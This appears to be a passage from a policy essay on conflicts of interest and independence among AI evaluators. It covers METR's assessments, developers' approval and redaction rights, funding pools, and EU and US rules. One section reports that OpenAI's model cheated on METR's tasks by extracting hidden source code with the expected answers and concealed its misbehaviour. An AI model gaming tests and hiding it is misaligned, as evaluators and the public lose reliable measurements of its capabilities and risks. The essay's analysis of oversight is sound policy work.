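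So METR disclosed more than the checklist question required. A look-back period would have made no difference here, because the job was in the future. But a recusal rule covering pending job offers could have taken the person off the assessment or limited their role. Job talks are arguably a stronger conflict than a past job, because the evaluator's prospects may depend on whether the company likes the report.

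METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a broader test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test covers past jobs, siblings and donors because it depends on the effect of a tie, not on its type. But METR decides what the reasonable outsider would think. A fixed list of questions leaves less room for judgement, so an evaluator would do best to use both the list and the test.

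A look-back period for recusal could greatly reduce the number of qualified evaluators, while one for disclosure would have almost no drawbacks. In December 2026, a four-year ban would reach back to December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would exclude nearly everyone who has worked at a leading developer since the current boom began. Many of the people who know how to inspect a frontier model's training learned to do it at those developers. A shorter ban, covering only the employer under assessment, would keep most of them available.

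### Anthropic's investment in an OpenAI assessor

AEF-1's control provision covers only the developer of the tested system. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaching section 2.2. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's stake.

In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led that round, is also a major investor in Anthropic.

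The investment and the appointment are both public. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the essay doesn't assume that Anthropic still holds the shares. OpenAI also chose Goodfire a year and a half after the investment became public, so it presumably thought the risk acceptable.

If Anthropic still owns a stake, it could benefit in two ways. A harsh report on OpenAI's models might send business customers to Anthropic, and Goodfire's staff may learn things inside OpenAI that would be useful to Anthropic. Disclosure helps with the first problem, because readers can take the stake into account. It does nothing about the second, which calls for an information barrier between Goodfire's assessors and its shareholders. Nothing published suggests that Goodfire has misused its position.

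AI evaluators could copy the joint conflict-of-interest rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Bak-Coleman explains that these rules treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as a relevant conflict. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire's staff could analyse OpenAI's models and explain what they found, while another embedded evaluator decided how serious the risk was. The letter's second condition, that each company embed several organisations, makes this division of work possible.

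The gap matters more for a leaderboard than for a single assessment. Suppose an operator ranks models from ten developers, one of which owns part of the operator. Section 2.2 applies when the operator tests the owner's models, because the owner is then the developer. When the operator tests the other nine developers' models, the owner is a competitor and only the duty to disclose applies, even though the owner can gain as much from a competitor's low score as from its own high one.

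### Relatives and donors

Bak-Coleman's criticism about family ties is correct, but the problem is easy to fix. In the essay's hypothetical case, a sister owns the shares, so a rule limited to spouses and dependants would not cover them. Adding siblings, parents and close business partners would take one more line on the form.

Donors are a harder case for independence rules. In the same invented case, the father invests in the company and his charity pays the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Epoch AI's funding comes close to the invented case. Nearly all of its itemised donations come from Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models Epoch tests.

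Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity still has an interest because it will have more to give away, perhaps to evaluators, if the stake rises in value. That interest is spread over many causes and is much weaker than an owner's.

Like an ownership limit, a rule on donors would need a threshold, because many large foundations hold shares in Microsoft or in Google's parent company through ordinary funds. The rule could apply only to donors who supply at least, say, a tenth of an evaluator's budget and have a direct stake in a developer the evaluator tests.

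### The developer's right to approve the report

An evaluator can have no shares, donors or relatives in the industry and still need the developer's permission to publish. METR has worked under three different sets of terms in 2026:

| Assessment | The developer's right | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | To review and approve the post | Required no change to conclusions or tone |
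| Anthropic's August Risk Report | To veto the review or redact any part | Made no redactions; suggested small changes |
| AI research at Anthropic, October | To redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential information and not conclusions about safety. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

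The results gave OpenAI plenty to care about. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

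| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A developer with a right of approval could press an evaluator to publish only the most convenient of these numbers. METR published all three, said that none was a robust measurement, and reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its right of approval to keep bad news out of the post, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a finding that threatened a launch. METR also partly relied on benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents that OpenAI had supplied, so OpenAI had some influence over the evidence before any review began.

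The second set of terms gave the developer even more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were checking the company's reasoning more than its models.

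By November METR had better terms and much deeper access, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

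This is probably close to what the Forum's letter allows, since the letter permits time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property or public safety. But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Conclusions drawn from ambiguous evidence depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so readers lose more by not seeing the evidence, and it matters a good deal whether one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company.

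AEF-1's control provision barely addresses any of these terms. A veto that a developer holds but doesn't use is, again, control that it "did not exercise". The letter's demand for full editorial control would rule out the first two sets of terms, but would allow the third if editorial control means control over conclusions and not over which evidence appears.

### Fear of losing access

A developer can also influence an evaluator more simply, by choosing whether to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and a ban on contingent pay doesn't prevent it either. Suppose an evaluator receives a flat $500,000 for a yearly assessment, whatever it finds. If a favourable report gives it a 90% chance of being hired again and a critical one 60%, the critical report costs it $150,000 in expected fees, though no contract links the fee to the result. An evaluator that takes no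 money has the same problem, because its staff can't study frontier models unless developers give them access.

The letter's fourth condition comes closer. It covers retaliation for unflattering conclusions and calls for funding that continues after them. But a developer that ends a contract can nearly always give another reason, such as cost, a change of focus or a preference for different expertise. A fixed term of several years would help, because for most of that term the evaluator would know that one critical report couldn't end the contract. The surest remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

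### A clearinghouse or a common fund

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a body that would give AI evaluators accreditation, funding and independence. The Federation argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an exaggeration, since government institutes also test models and Epoch AI runs tests that no developer ordered. But the developer usually chooses the assessor when an assessment needs private access.

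Accreditation could help enforce rules like AEF-1. An evaluator that hides a competitor's stake now risks only its reputation, but it would risk its business if developers or regulators accepted reports only from accredited evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, as the researchers did with auditors in the Gujarat experiment, an evaluator would have much less reason to please the company it was assessing. But the clearinghouse would itself become a powerful operator and would need its own rules on past employment and donors. It would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts that Bak-Coleman complains about.

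Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a cheaper alternative, in which the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. According to the plan, philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too small and unpredictable to support an industry of assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

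Pooling weakens each developer's leverage over its own assessor. If six companies contributed equally and one withdrew, every evaluator would lose about a sixth of its income from the fund, whereas an evaluator with a single client would lose all its income if that client left. But all six companies might prefer assessments that are quick, narrow and confidential, and an association they control could easily arrange that. In Gujarat, the regulator worked with the researchers, and polluters didn't run the pool. The developers' money is much less of a problem if someone else appoints the fund's managers and selects the assessors.

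A clearinghouse and a common fund would both address how evaluators are paid, and the clearinghouse could also address how they are chosen. Neither would stop a developer from owning part of an evaluator unless its rules also covered ownership.

### European and American terms

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest wording on independence. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the developer has no say in the appointment. The experts must meet the criteria in Article 68, which include independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The word "any" avoids the gap in AEF-1, because an expert who was independent of OpenAI but worked for Anthropic would not qualify to assess either company's models.

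The same law gives these experts access that a developer can't simply withdraw. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, the Act refers to access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April, the institute commented on a draft of more detailed terms that would also cover the model's internal parameters, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute welcomed the draft partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers.

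These rules apply when the Commission orders an evaluation. For assessments that developers arrange themselves, the EU has a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories appoint qualified independent outside evaluators for models that carry systemic risk, with some exceptions, such as when they search and find nobody suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. The report can influence later rules but isn't binding.

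American terms depend more on companies' promises. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that wording, the developer picks its partner and can apply its own definition of independence, so a company could in good faith choose an evaluator that also sells its products. The pledge may still have done some good, since Anthropic announced METR's access within weeks of publicly committing to stronger outside assessment.

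### Three arrangements under each text

No leaderboard operator has to follow any of these texts. Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta, could adopt AEF-1 and still rank Meta's competitors if it disclosed the stake. Arena could likewise keep ranking models from developers that pay it if it disclosed the payments. A company could not meet the standard when testing its own model, because the developer and the evaluator would be the same organisation. It could still test its rivals' models if it disclosed that its staff worked for a competitor.

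Operators that followed the letter would have to make bigger changes. Google could not run FACTS Grounding as an independent evaluator, and Arena would have to stop selling other services to the frontier developers it assessed. Meta's non-voting shares in Scale are the hardest case, because they give Meta 49% ownership but no formal power to govern the company.

In the table, "banned" means the evaluator would fail the text's conditions. The AI Act entries apply only to experts the Commission appoints, and the White House accord entries are based on Anthropic's summary.

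| Text | House entry | Contestant owns part of the evaluator | Contestant is a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Banned for the evaluator's own model; disclosed when it tests rivals | Disclosed; banned if the tested developer exercises control | Disclosed; banned if the tested developer exercises financial control |
| Forum's letter | Banned if the evaluator is a frontier AI company | Banned if the company owns or governs the evaluator; a small stake is disclosed | Banned if the other business is significant; otherwise disclosed |
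| AI Act, Article 68 criteria | Banned | Probably banned | Probably banned if the expert depends on the income |
| White House accord | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | Depends on the meaning of "independent" |
| Code of a leaderboard that adopts none of these | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
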